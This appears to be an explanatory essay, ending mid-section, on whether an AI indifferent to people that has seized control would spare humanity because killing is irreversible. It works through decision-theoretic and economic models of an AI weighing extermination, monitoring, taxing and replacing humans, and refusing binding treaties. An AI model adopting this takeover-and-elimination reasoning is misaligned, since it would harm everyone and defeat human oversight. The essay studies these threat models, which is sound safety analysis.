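# Would a secure AI spare humans because killing cannot be undone?

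## The choice an AI would face after taking control

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often consider a scenario in which AI systems take control of the world from humans. Most of their work is about how to prevent this, but some is about what would happen to people afterwards. One argument is that even an AI with no concern for human welfare would have a selfish reason to leave people alive, at least for a time, because it could still kill them later if it found a reason to, but could not undo killing them. Critics reply that waiting is also risky for the AI, because living humans could build something dangerous, possibly a second AI, before the first one could stop them.

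In this debate, a takeover means that AI systems seize effectively all power from humans, against human wishes. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, excludes cases where AIs acquire their power through trade with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. An indifferent AI gives human welfare no weight and values humans only as means to its goals. A secure AI has taken over, no longer needs humans to run its hardware, and faces little present danger from them.

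Suppose an AI that is both indifferent and secure is deciding what to do about the eight billion or so people who remain. It could choose elimination, which means killing all of them to remove them as a threat, or deferral, which means leaving them alive for now while keeping the ability to kill them later. An AI that confined people, disarmed them or took most of the planet would still be deferring as long as they lived. Killing everyone but storing information about them would count as elimination. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that they "mostly" expect a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to kill everyone, and allow that it might keep records of the people it killed.

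No AI has ever taken control, so nobody can check the reasoning against a real case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, doubts that anyone could do so safely. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that an AI with a real opportunity to take over is in a fundamentally different situation from one without it, and that tests in artificial settings cannot show how it would behave. Researchers can only reason about a hypothetical agent that has long-term goals and picks whatever serves them best. Even the long-term goals are an assumption. The research group AI Impacts, in a post on whether an AI that killed all humans might doom itself, notes that it is not obvious such a system would have them. Any conclusion is a prediction about what would serve the AI and has no bearing on what is right.

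### Killing for security and killing for resources

An indifferent AI could have two security motives for eliminating humans. They might interfere with it directly by switching off its computers, sabotaging its power supply or attacking its factories. They might also build a rival AI powerful enough to contest its control. A secure AI would have little reason to fear direct interference, since a system that people could easily switch off would not be secure.

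The risk that humans would build a rival AI is harder to dismiss. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that humans have just produced one superintelligence and could produce another. The second might stand a chance against the first AI even if humans alone would not. MIRI calls this threat "competition for control" and expects that an AI with an easy way to permanently eliminate all rivals would probably take it.

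Resources could give an AI a separate reason to kill people. Human bodies and the rest of the biosphere contain usable energy and matter, and people depend on air, water and sunlight that an AI could put to other uses. Soares argues that a truly indifferent AI would harvest the biosphere whenever it held more energy than harvesting it would take, and would harvest the sun too. He is replying to the common objection that an AI would mine asteroids instead because space holds far more resources, and he says the AI would not have to choose. People could also die without the AI having any motive to kill them. MIRI describes self-replicating machinery that spreads exponentially and makes the Earth uninhabitable within a few months through waste and heat, which could happen even if the AI were too powerful to regard humans as a threat.

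An AI might kill people because they threaten it or because it wants the atoms in their bodies, and removing the first motive does little about the second. An AI worried about its security can disarm or watch people instead, and it has less to worry about as its power grows. Those measures don't help an AI that wants the atoms, because harmless people contain the same atoms as dangerous ones. That AI still has some reason to wait, since killing cannot be undone, but it has to weigh that against the delay in getting the atoms.

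In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates a chance of around 25% that humans would literally go extinct if misaligned AIs (AIs whose goals depart badly from what their developers intended) took over. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points of that, and an active wish to kill people, or to alter them in ways as bad as death, for about 4. He gives a 5% chance that killing to win or keep power would cause extinction in cases where industrial expansion has not already done so. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the numbers deserve little confidence. If they are roughly right, though, the security motive accounts for the smaller part of the danger, and for even less once an AI is secure, because the 5% includes people killed during the takeover. Even a flawless argument for deferral would therefore leave most of the estimated extinction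 risk in place.

### The two arguments

An AI that defers has to pay for it. The upkeep cost is the resources and time it gives up by keeping humans alive, for instance by slowing its industry so that they can go on breathing. Guarding them is a separate expense. Monitoring means watching humans closely enough to find and stop a dangerous project in time, and residual risk is the chance that living humans still do the AI serious harm despite monitoring. In return the AI gets option value, the extra worth of a choice that leaves other choices open until more is known. (Economists call this form of it quasi-option value.)

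The argument for deferral has five premises:

1. A secure AI still has things to learn, and it may later find a use for living humans that it cannot now foresee.
2. Elimination cannot be undone, or could be undone only at great cost.
3. An AI that can kill all humans now will still be able to do so later.
4. Upkeep and monitoring cost very little compared with everything else the AI controls.
5. With monitoring in place, residual risk stays negligible for as long as the AI waits.

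Deferral therefore serves the AI's goals better than elimination does, but this conclusion holds only for now. The AI can redo the calculation whenever it learns something new.

The counterargument also has five premises:

1. Humans who stay alive keep the ability to build dangerous things, a rival AI above all.
2. Their ability may grow faster than the AI's monitoring, so that a project could succeed before the AI finds and stops it.
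3. A rival AI could take some or all of the first AI's control, and the first AI might never get it back.
4. Killing everyone is cheaper than monitoring good enough to prevent this.
5. Any use that living humans might have is too small, or too easy to obtain in some other way, to justify the risk.

It follows that elimination serves the AI's goals better, and that it should come early.

Both sides can agree that killing everyone is final, but they disagree about whether putting off the decision keeps every option open. If a rival wins, the first AI loses the ability to kill humans later, along with everything else it controlled. Its power to kill therefore lasts only if the remaining risk of losing control is negligible. The AI has to compare two irreversible losses: some future use for humans, and its own control of the world. For almost any goal, losing control is far worse, so a small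 chance of it could outweigh a much larger chance of regretting the killing. How small that chance would have to be for sparing humans to be the better choice depends on numbers that nobody has.

A treaty between humans and the AI would face a commitment problem, in which a peaceful deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. Humans could promise never to build a rival, and an AI that could rely on this promise would have little need to monitor them. But people alive today cannot bind those born later, and the AI would keep the power to kill whenever it liked.

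### Where the argument came from

The argument for deferral began in an open letter to future AIs, Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2017). Turchin entered it for a prize in AI alignment, the field concerned with giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. He expected that a future AI would read everything humans had written about AI, and he offered it around forty reasons to preserve humanity whatever its own goals might be. One reader objected that his arguments were weak evidence at best because he was so plainly motivated to argue against being exterminated. Turchin replied that a strong interest in an outcome may help a person find powerful arguments for it, and that it is better to analyse arguments than to discount them unread. That is fair, but trying to persuade an AI did affect his reasoning. In the later text he concedes that many of his arguments are weak and explains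 that he is collecting all he can, hoping that at least one will work.

The passage on finality appears in that later text, version 0.79 of *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021). It answers an objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite even if the chance is small. Critics of the wager say that small chances point in both directions. Applied to the AI, the objection would be that humans might prove useful but might equally rebel. Turchin denies that the two cases are symmetrical, because extermination is a "one-time irreversible action" that the AI could still take later if a reason appeared, while an AI that had already killed everyone would have lost some of its options. He adds that the AI could make the risk from living humans arbitrarily low. He gives this claim very little support, although the whole case for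 waiting depends on it and the counterargument directly contradicts it.

Turchin argues more generally that an AI should postpone every irreversible act until it has finished improving itself or has explored and modelled the whole universe, whichever comes first. If it must kill humanity, he asks it to do so as late as possible and in a way it could reverse.

In 2023 James Miller of Smith College, Olle Häggström of Chalmers University of Technology, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville and Alexander Miller published another open letter to a future superintelligence, citing Turchin for several of its points. Their first argument is the one about finality, which they call by the economic term "option value". They reason that an AI planning to convert planet-sized masses into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, so it should value keeping its options open.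 They accept that such an AI might be able to bring humans back after killing them, but they question whether this would take fewer resources than leaving them alive.

Soares published the best-known statement of the opposing view in the same year, but not in reply to either letter. He was addressing people who thought an indifferent AI might leave humanity alone. His main reason for disagreeing was resources, which he considered sufficient. His second reason was the rival AI, and he added a footnote on why killing people would be easier than monitoring them. He does not discuss the value of waiting, and neither letter covers how an AI would monitor people trying to evade it.

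### Young and mature AI

Turchin wrote mainly for what he calls a young AI, one that has started to improve itself and has passed human level but is not yet superintelligent. It is still fighting for dominance, and humans may try to turn it off. A mature AI is past that stage. He illustrates the difference with two fictional machines. Skynet, the military computer of the *Terminator* films, kills humans because they fight back, while the paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, kills them for their atoms. A young AI is closer to Skynet's situation, and Turchin supposes that being turned off would be a billion times worse for it than going without those atoms, a figure he does not derive. Both motives fade as the AI grows, because once it has colonised half the galaxy, it has little to fear or gain from the Earth.

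Others who disagree with Turchin about much else also think weaker AIs have more reason to kill. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying beneath Soares's post, thought that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but that the advantage would be negligible for a very powerful one. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes, expects a less powerful AI to kill a larger share of people because it would be less confident of winning otherwise.

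Whether the AI is secure affects the answer. The case for deferral is weakest for a young AI, which could lose everything before it learned anything worth waiting for. But a young AI has a different reason to spare people, because it needs them. Turchin observes that if it killed everyone, electricity production would stop and so would its computers. The AI could try to enslave or persuade the people whose skills it lacked, but AI Impacts considers this significantly harder than winning over a small, selected group, since it would need the cooperation of all the relevant people around the world. A secure AI, by definition, no longer needs people, so the argument for sparing them has to rest on option value.

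Turchin goes further and doubts that killing for safety would ever make sense. As long as the AI depends on humans, killing them would kill it too. Once it runs on its own machinery (he imagines a cloud of microscopic robots somewhere in the ocean), even nuclear weapons could not destroy it. He thinks the period in between, when the AI could survive without humans but they could still hurt it, would probably not exist, or would be very short. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of interference, but it does not address the risk of a rival AI, because a machine that can survive a nuclear strike may still lose to another superintelligence. A secure AI, as defined, is safe from everything humans have today, but not necessarily from what they might build in ten years.

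## How the option to act later gets its value

About fifty years ago, economists worked out how to value postponing a decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when development would be permanent and the value of the land in its natural state is still unknown. They showed that a planner who ignores the chance of learning more will undervalue preservation, and they called the missing amount quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached much the same conclusion by studying a ring highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average choose the irreversible course too often.

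Neither result depends on a dislike of risk. The economist Burton Weisbrod introduced a different "option value" in 1964, which later research traced to risk aversion, according to Graham-Tomasi's review of the field, *Quasi-Option Value* (1993). An argument built on Arrow and Fisher's version therefore doesn't have to assume that an AI is cautious, only that it prefers the choice with the higher expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

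In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) set out the problem in two periods. In the first, a planner either develops the land or leaves it alone. Development is permanent, but a planner who left the land alone can choose again in the second period. The planner knows the first period's benefits from the start, but learns about the second period's benefits only after the first choice and before the second. They also assume that the planner learns the same things whether or not the land is developed in the first period.

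Their example is a wild perennial relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and that breeders might use to produce a cheaper crop. Using partly hypothetical figures, they put the chance of any benefit at 25% from preserving the land and 90% from developing it. The expected future benefits were $0.76 billion for preservation and $3.11 billion for development, and the option value was $0.33 billion. So even though development had about four times the expected future benefits, a planner should leave the land alone unless developing it at once would bring in at least $0.33 billion more during the first period.

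### Humans in place of the land

An AI's choice about humans fits the same model, with killing humans in place of development and waiting in place of preservation. Let killing everyone now be worth 0 to the AI, with all other values measured relative to that. Let c be the value the AI loses by sparing humans during the first period. Let v be the value to the AI of keeping humans for good after that, which may be positive or negative. The AI learns v only at the end of the first period. E[v] is the expected value of v.

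If the AI could choose only once, sparing humans would be worth E[v] − c. If it can choose again, it will keep them alive if v turns out positive and kill them if it turns out negative. The second period is then worth max(v, 0), the larger of v and 0, so sparing humans for now is worth E[max(v, 0)] − c.

An AI that could choose again but had learned nothing in the meantime would have only the average to go on. It would keep humans if E[v] was positive and kill them otherwise, so its second period would be worth max(E[v], 0). Option value is the difference that learning makes:

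Option value = E[max(v, 0)] − max(E[v], 0)

This is Fisher and Hanemann's definition applied to humans. It can never be negative, because free information cannot hurt an agent that can ignore it. Whatever v turns out to be, max(v, 0) is at least as large as both v and 0, so its average is at least as large as the larger of E[v] and 0.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that humans turn out to be worth +10 to the AI. Otherwise they are worth −1, because keeping them uses up resources and brings nothing in return. Let c be 0.01. Then:

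E[v] = 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.89

E[max(v, 0)] = 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.10

| What the AI does | Value to the AI |
|---|---|
| Kills everyone now | 0 |
| Spares humans for good, whatever it learns | −0.90 |
| Spares humans now and decides after learning v | +0.09 |

Humans have negative expected value for the AI, but it still does best by keeping them for now, because it gives up 0.01 to hold an option worth 0.10. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes similar spending in environmental policy as a premium for staying flexible while new information comes in.

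The numbers are invented to illustrate the argument. The size of the likely loss doesn't affect the value of waiting. If useless humans were worth −1,000 instead of −1, waiting would still be worth +0.09, because the AI would kill them before the loss began. Waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a good result, multiplied by its value, exceeds c. If a good result is worth 10 and c is 0.01, a chance of just over one in a thousand is enough.

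Humans gain much less from this than the AI does, because in 99 cases out of 100 the AI learns that they are not worth keeping and kills them after all. The +0.09 depends on the AI keeping the power to kill. If it bound itself to spare humans for good, it would be back at −0.90. An AI that delayed killing only for the option value would therefore refuse the kind of binding agreement that could solve the commitment problem.

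### When the option is worth less than it costs

Fisher and Hanemann's option value can be positive even when waiting is a mistake, because it is the value of information to someone who has already decided to wait. If c were 0.50 in the example, the option value would still be 0.10, but the AI would lose 0.40 by sparing humans. It would do better to kill everyone at once, and it would have no reason to give up anything for information about v.

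According to Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), the economist Myrick Freeman confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation when he argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. They agreed that the net benefit can be negative. They also pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had never opposed all irreversible actions. In Arrow and Fisher's original paper, irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, and those benefits still have to be weighed against the costs "in the usual way".

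Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman that quasi-option value comes out of a properly structured analysis and is not a separate benefit to add to it. It corrects the mistake of a planner who works with averages and forgets that later decisions can use later knowledge. A planner who has already calculated E[max(v, 0)] needs no such correction. This weakens the open letters to future AIs that Turchin and others have written. An AI capable of taking over the world would presumably plan for its own later decisions, so it would already have counted the value of waiting. A letter might change its estimate of v or c, but reminding it that killing is final would add nothing.

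The opposite mistake is to underrate waiting by comparing killing now only with never killing. In the example, killing everyone now is worth 0 and never killing them is worth −0.90, so killing now is better than never killing by 0.90, nine times the option value. But an AI that waits can still kill later and get most of the same gain. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, calls the value of being able to act later, even without learning anything, the simple option value. Here it is 0.89. His rule is to act now only if the gain over never acting exceeds the sum of the two option values. That sum is 0.99, which is 0.09 more than the gain from killing now, so the rule favors waiting, in agreement with the table.

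Traeger also shows that enough impatience can make it better to act now than to wait. One of his examples is a project that costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Investing today has an expected gain of 1. An investor who waits a period learns the outcome and invests only if it is good, which raises the expected gain to 1.5. But that gain comes later, so an investor who values the next period at less than two-thirds of this one should invest immediately, even though both option values are positive. The AI in the example with humans would kill everyone immediately only if it were far more impatient, valuing the second period at less than a tenth of the first.

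### The conditions for waiting to pay

Waiting has option value only if the AI can learn something relevant from it. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* makes the general point that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Some possible findings must also favour sparing humans and others killing them. Graham-Tomasi proves, for decisions about natural resources, that the prospect of better information adds no value if all the news will be good or all of it will be bad. If the AI is certain that v lies between −1 and −0.1, it will kill everyone whatever the exact figure turns out to be, so its option value is zero. An AI that already understands humans well enough to rule out any future use for them is in this position, however much it has yet to learn about the rest of the universe.

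The option's value also depends on how the AI learns. Fisher and Hanemann's result holds when information arrives independently of the irreversible act. Sometimes only the act can provide it, as when an oil company has to drill off the California coast to find out how much oil is there. Fisher and Hanemann accept in their 1985 paper that this strengthens the case for some development. An AI that wanted to know whether its industry could run without people might learn this by killing some of them. But most of what it could learn about the value of humans would come from studying living ones, which favours keeping them alive.

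The AI must also be free to act on what it learns. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, note that later information has no economic value to a decision-maker who can no longer respond to it. An AI that would kill humans on a fixed date whatever it found out would gain nothing by waiting, and would use resources to keep them alive in the meantime. The same is true of an AI that could never bring itself to kill humans, but it would spare them regardless of this argument.

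Finally, killing has to remain as feasible later as it is now. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the general question well: the post asks how far a similar action later on could still bring similar benefits with similarly low harms. The example is quite sensitive to this. Suppose that waiting makes it more expensive to kill everyone, by an amount k. The AI pays k in the 99% of cases where humans turn out to be useless, so waiting is worth:

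0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × k − 0.01 = 0.09 − 0.99k

This falls to zero when k is about 0.09. Waiting is therefore a mistake if the AI's loss from killing rises by a tenth of what it would lose from useless humans.

In some problems, the effects of failing to act cannot be undone. Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper is about polluted lakes, which may never recover if the authorities wait too long to control the pollution. Acting early in such cases keeps options open. When the damage comes late or is only temporary, acting and waiting can each preserve some useful flexibility, and the prospect of learning more may favour either. An AI that might lose control of the world while it waited would also have to allow for the possibility that delay would close off its options.

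The original results also concern all-or-nothing choices, or choices whose benefits rise in a straight line with the amount developed. But an AI could kill most people and keep a few. Economists have disagreed about whether the prospect of learning still favours restraint when a decision-maker can choose any amount. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it usually does, and that the exceptions are special cases with probably little practical importance. Even so, an AI could show restraint about the last few thousand people and very little about everyone else. If ten thousand people would be nearly as useful to it as eight billion, it could keep most of the option with a small fraction of what sparing everyone would require. Option value would then give it a reason to avoid causing extinction, but little reason to avoid mass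 killing.

### Turchin's reply to the critics of Pascal's wager

The model can be used to test Turchin's reply to the critics of Pascal's wager, who would say that the chance of humans proving useful cancels against the chance of their rebelling. Suppose v is +10 with a probability of 1%, −10 with a probability of 1%, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of keeping humans for good is 0, so an AI that had to choose once and for all would not accept a loss of even 0.01 to spare them. An AI that can wait and learn v would keep humans in the good case and kill them in the bad one. Waiting gives it an expected gain of 0.10 from the good case, minus the 0.01 it loses by sparing humans in the meantime, for a total of +0.09. Turchin is right that chances that cancel in a single choice need not cancel when one of the choices can be made later.

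His reply works only if the AI recognises the bad case in time. It might learn that humans would rebel by discovering their plans, but it might also learn this from the rebellion. Let q be the probability that it finds out early enough to prevent the loss. Waiting is then worth:

0.10 − 0.10 × (1 − q) − 0.01 = 0.10q − 0.01

With perfect warning, q is 1 and the AI gains 0.09, as before. With no warning, q is 0, the two chances cancel, as the critics say, and the AI is left with the loss from waiting. It breaks even when q is 10%. That threshold is easy to meet only because the example assumes a rebellion would be as bad for the AI as useful humans would be good, and losing control of the world could be much worse. So the finality of killing breaks the symmetry only if the AI can also get advance warning.

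Turchin gives two more reasons for thinking the cases differ, but neither is convincing. He estimates that killing everyone would eliminate half of the AI's options. But the number of options is a poor measure of their value, and an option the AI would never use is worth nothing to it. He also argues that Pascal's wager requires an action, whereas sparing people requires none. But deferring is an action too, and c represents what the AI gives up by doing it.

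Turchin raises another objection to the wager, which the finality of killing does not answer. An AI might ignore every small chance of a large payoff so that nobody could manipulate it with improbable promises and threats. If it treated any probability below 2% as zero, the option in the example would become worthless. Turchin replies that some of his reasons for sparing humans are not improbable, and that the chances of several dozen weak reasons add up to something an AI could not neglect. But reasons for killing people add up as well. Whether his list outweighs them depends on what humans might be useful for, which arguments about timing cannot settle.

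### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues studied an idealised agent that moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward in each, set by a reward function. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. They proved that, given certain symmetries in the environment, for most reward functions an optimal policy makes the choice that leaves more outcomes within reach.

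Suppose, for example, that one door leads to a single room and another leads to a hallway with three rooms, and an agent must eventually settle in one of the four for good. If the rewards for the rooms are drawn at random from the same distribution, the best room is behind the second door three times out of four. Most goals would therefore lead an agent that cares mainly about the long run to choose the second door. The paper's best-known application is to shutdown. An agent that has been switched off is stuck in one state, so most reward functions favour staying on.

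The theorem differs from quasi-option value in who is uncertain. Fisher and Hanemann's planner is uncertain about the world and expects to learn more. Turner's agent already has a fixed reward function and an optimal policy for it, so it has nothing to find out. The uncertainty belongs to an observer who does not know the agent's reward function. The observer can conclude from the theorem that many possible goals would favour keeping options open, but not that any particular AI would gain from sparing humans. If an AI wants only paperclips and knows that humans will never help it make them, the fact that most other goals would have favoured waiting is irrelevant to its decision.

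Turner later became critical of attempts to apply the theorem to real AI systems. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that training a system with rewards does not necessarily produce a system that tries to obtain them, so we may learn little about trained policies from facts about optimal ones. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that agents with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave them more options later, but he concluded that such biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

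Even for an ideal agent, both sides of the debate about deferral could cite the theorem. A supporter of deferral can say that an AI which spares humans may still end up in a world with or without them, while elimination leaves only a world without them, so sparing them is at least as good for most goals. A supporter of elimination can answer that the AI's other options depend on its own power. If surviving humans could take that power away, they would threaten nearly every future the AI might want, while killing them would close off comparatively few. The theorem favours whichever choice leaves more outcomes within reach, and that depends on how dangerous surviving humans would be.

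## What an AI could gain by keeping humans alive

An indifferent AI gets option value from sparing humans only if they might turn out to be worth more to it alive than dead. The example in the last section assumed a 1% chance of this. Turchin and the 2023 open letter suggested many ways it could happen, and Kanad Chakrabarti's *Epistle to the Successor* (2025) later updated the letter with ideas from its readers. Most of the suggestions concern human labour, information about humans, payment from others who care about humans, a reputation for good conduct, the chance that the AI is in a test, or the AI's doubts about its own goals.

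### Work that machines cannot yet do

A new AI would need people to keep its hardware running, and a post from AI Impacts explains why this dependence would be hard to end. Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step depends on a few companies, and much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. An AI might work this out for itself, but if it killed everyone before it had made chips and run a power grid without people, it would be risking its future on untested skills. A reader objected that the post exaggerates these difficulties because its author had not tried to solve them as an AI in that position would.

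An AI that had already taken over could find out fairly quickly whether it could make chips without humans. AI Impacts points out that humans would easily notice an AI practising semiconductor manufacturing, but this matters only while they can still stop it. After a takeover, the AI could build its own factories openly and keep people alive in case the factories failed. Option value gives it a good reason to spare people until it has replaced a full generation of chips without their help. A secure AI has already done this, so it no longer has that reason.

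Even an AI that needs people may not treat them well. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, modelled populations of AI systems that compete to reproduce, while humans decide which ones to restore after a failure. Systems built on the same technology tend to fail together. If humans first restore the systems that have helped them, helping works like insurance, and natural selection can favour it. This requires that humans judge fairly accurately which systems have helped, and that the systems keep needing humans. Once the systems can restore themselves well enough, selection favours those that don't help, even if humans never misjudge. After a takeover, people would also no longer choose which AI to repair.

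Lo and Zhao found one protection that requires no such judgment, though self-sufficiency removes it too. In their model, AI systems that cannot restore themselves grow weaker as people die out and then do less harm, so they never drive the human population to zero.

### Thompson's model of a patient AI

The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even an AI far stronger than humans would have a lasting interest in what they produce. He borrows the idea from Mancur Olson, who argued that an autocrat who expects to stay in power doesn't take everything, because he has a stake in the country's future output.

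Thompson's AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans produce the zinc, and they can neither punish the AI nor escape to a rival. In each period the AI can trade for zinc, steal all of it, or tax it, taking some but leaving people enough to make further production worthwhile. Stealing brings in S in the first period, but people then have little reason to produce more, so the AI gets only s in every later period. Taxing brings in T every period, where T is less than S but more than s. Trading brings in less than any of these, so the AI never trades.

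Let δ be the value the AI puts on the next period relative to this one, so that a patient AI has a δ close to 1. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is the discounted amount of zinc the AI loses in the next period, and the right side is the extra zinc it gets today by stealing. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI taxes whenever δ is at least 0.5.

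Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. It might bind itself to a fixed tax rate if that persuaded people to produce more. Thompson accepts that the AI might still enslave people, and argues only that a patient owner would provide food, health care and education wherever these raised output.

In this argument, the AI keeps people alive for what they already produce, so the argument does not depend on option value. It holds only if people continue to produce something that the AI could not get by other means with fewer resources.

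### When machines outproduce people

Thompson's AI can trade, steal or tax, but it cannot kill people and put machines in their place. Suppose that it could. It would pay K once to build the machines, which would then produce M per period from the land, energy and materials that people had been using. Replacing people would be worth M/(1 − δ) − K, which is more than taxing them when:

M − T > K(1 − δ)

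If the machines produce less than the AI could collect in tax, it keeps the people. If they produce even slightly more, a sufficiently patient AI replaces them, because the right side shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 1. Here are the totals with the same figures as before, an M of 7 and a K of 20:

| What the AI does | Value if δ = 0.9 | Value if δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes people | 60 | 600 |
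| Steals everything | 28 | 208 |
| Kills people and replaces them | 50 | 680 |

An AI that looks far enough ahead will accept almost any one-time loss for a small permanent gain. The patience that protects people in Thompson's model therefore endangers them once machines can do slightly better than they can.

Thompson argues from comparative advantage that the AI would still want human output. Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. An AI might make zinc more efficiently than people do, but its processing power might be more valuable for designing nanomachines, so it would leave the zinc to people. The argument would be good if the AI had a fixed amount of processing power and people used nothing it wanted. But an AI that can build more machines could make zinc without taking any off more important work, and people occupy land and use energy.

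Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that comparative advantage does not imply that people can turn a given amount of sunlight into more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could. It also did not imply that Europeans would always profit more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land, because Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more than the land.

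Economists' arguments about ordinary employment give little more reason to expect an AI to keep humans alive. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, which is fairly hopeful about human work, concedes that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides share the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that it doesn't guarantee wages above any particular level. People still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. *What Will Remain for People to Do* identifies two other kinds of work that might survive: tasks that people prefer a human to do, and tasks that they think require human moral judgment. Both depend on customers with human tastes, which an indifferent AI would not have.

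In his conclusion, Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to steal from them, but its industry might do them great harm, and he suggests that they could pay it to limit the harm. They would probably have nothing to pay with, because the AI could take anything they already had and its machines could make anything they offered to produce. Elsewhere in the paper, people protect themselves by refusing to produce a surplus until the AI pays in advance, but that threat works only on an AI that wants the surplus. His model therefore gives an AI a good reason to spare productive people only until machines outproduce them.

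### What living people could teach an AI

An AI might keep people alive because it could learn from them. Turchin suggests that an AI might want to simulate human history to help solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such a large universe shows no sign of aliens. Humanity may be the only technological civilisation the AI can study, so human history might provide clues about what others are like. The 2023 letter makes the more modest offer that most people would happily go on producing training data in return for their lives.

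This would favour delaying the killing only if living people supplied something that the AI could not get from stored data or a few survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently doubt that the AI would need more than records. The AI could judge quite early whether it needed more, by tracking how much it learned from each further year of observation.

Some questions would take longer to answer, such as how societies change over centuries. But a society under an AI's control would be a poor guide to how aliens develop on their own. If the AI let people develop freely to get better evidence, it would increase the risk that they built a rival.

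### Payment from aliens and distant agents

An AI might also replace people with something other than machines. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares humans with cows, which survive partly because nobody can yet turn their matter into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow meat, the number of cows may collapse. He argues that an AI would likewise stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone it didn't have to pay. So v, from the last section, should measure how much more humans are worth than the best thing the AI could make from the same resources. Humans are unlikely to be worth more as workers or informants, but they easily could be if someone else would pay to keep those particular humans alive.

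Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes, considers two kinds of agents that might reward an AI for keeping humans alive. The first is aliens the AI may meet as it spreads through space. The second is partners in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. If quantum events split the world into many branches, these partners might be humans in other branches who succeeded in giving their AI good goals. Greenblatt thinks that even a tiny fraction of such agents could offer enough, because keeping people alive would take so little of the AI's resources. He puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to spare people at perhaps 85%, counting both these rewards and any concern the AI itself has for people.

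A commenter beneath the notes put it at no more than 10–15%, with most of that coming from aliens. The commenter doubted that kindness alone would be enough, because the aliens would have to be sad about losing humans in particular, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects aliens to value human civilisation, but less so if the aliens object to killing itself. One reply to Soares pointed out that common-sense morality gives people who already exist a special claim. Aliens who agreed would not accept replacements, though nobody knows whether any aliens think that way.

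Soares (posting as So8res) is also sceptical about distant humans. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, he disputes the suggestion that an AI would leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. He argued in the comments that a 20% chance of success need not mean that humans succeed in 20% of branches, because the outcome may already be nearly fixed without our knowing it. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, humans succeed in only about one in 38 sextillion (2^75) of the branches. Humans in those branches would then struggle to buy the rest a single star with everything they owned. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replies that the branches need not have split so recently, and that a civilisation that diverged from ours 200 years ago could still be similar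 enough to want to help.

An AI could settle the question of acausal trade by thinking about it, but it might have to wait a very long time to meet aliens. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest civilisation expanding through space is probably at least 100 million light years away, since a closer one would already have conquered the Earth. If the AI and that civilisation both expanded at close to the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years.

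### A record of good conduct

An AI might also spare people to earn the trust of others. The 2023 letter argues that other powerful AIs would be less willing to deal with an AI that had killed humans and seized their property, and that aliens might judge it the same way. The letter also suggests that the AI could set an example for the AIs it creates, some of which would be too far away to supervise closely and might come to have different goals. If AIs made a practice of sparing their creators, the AI would have less to fear from those it had created.

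This argument works only if others expect the AI to treat them as it treats humans. One reader of the letter, answering in the role of an AI, asked why they would. European powers kept making treaties with one another while breaking treaties with Native Americans.

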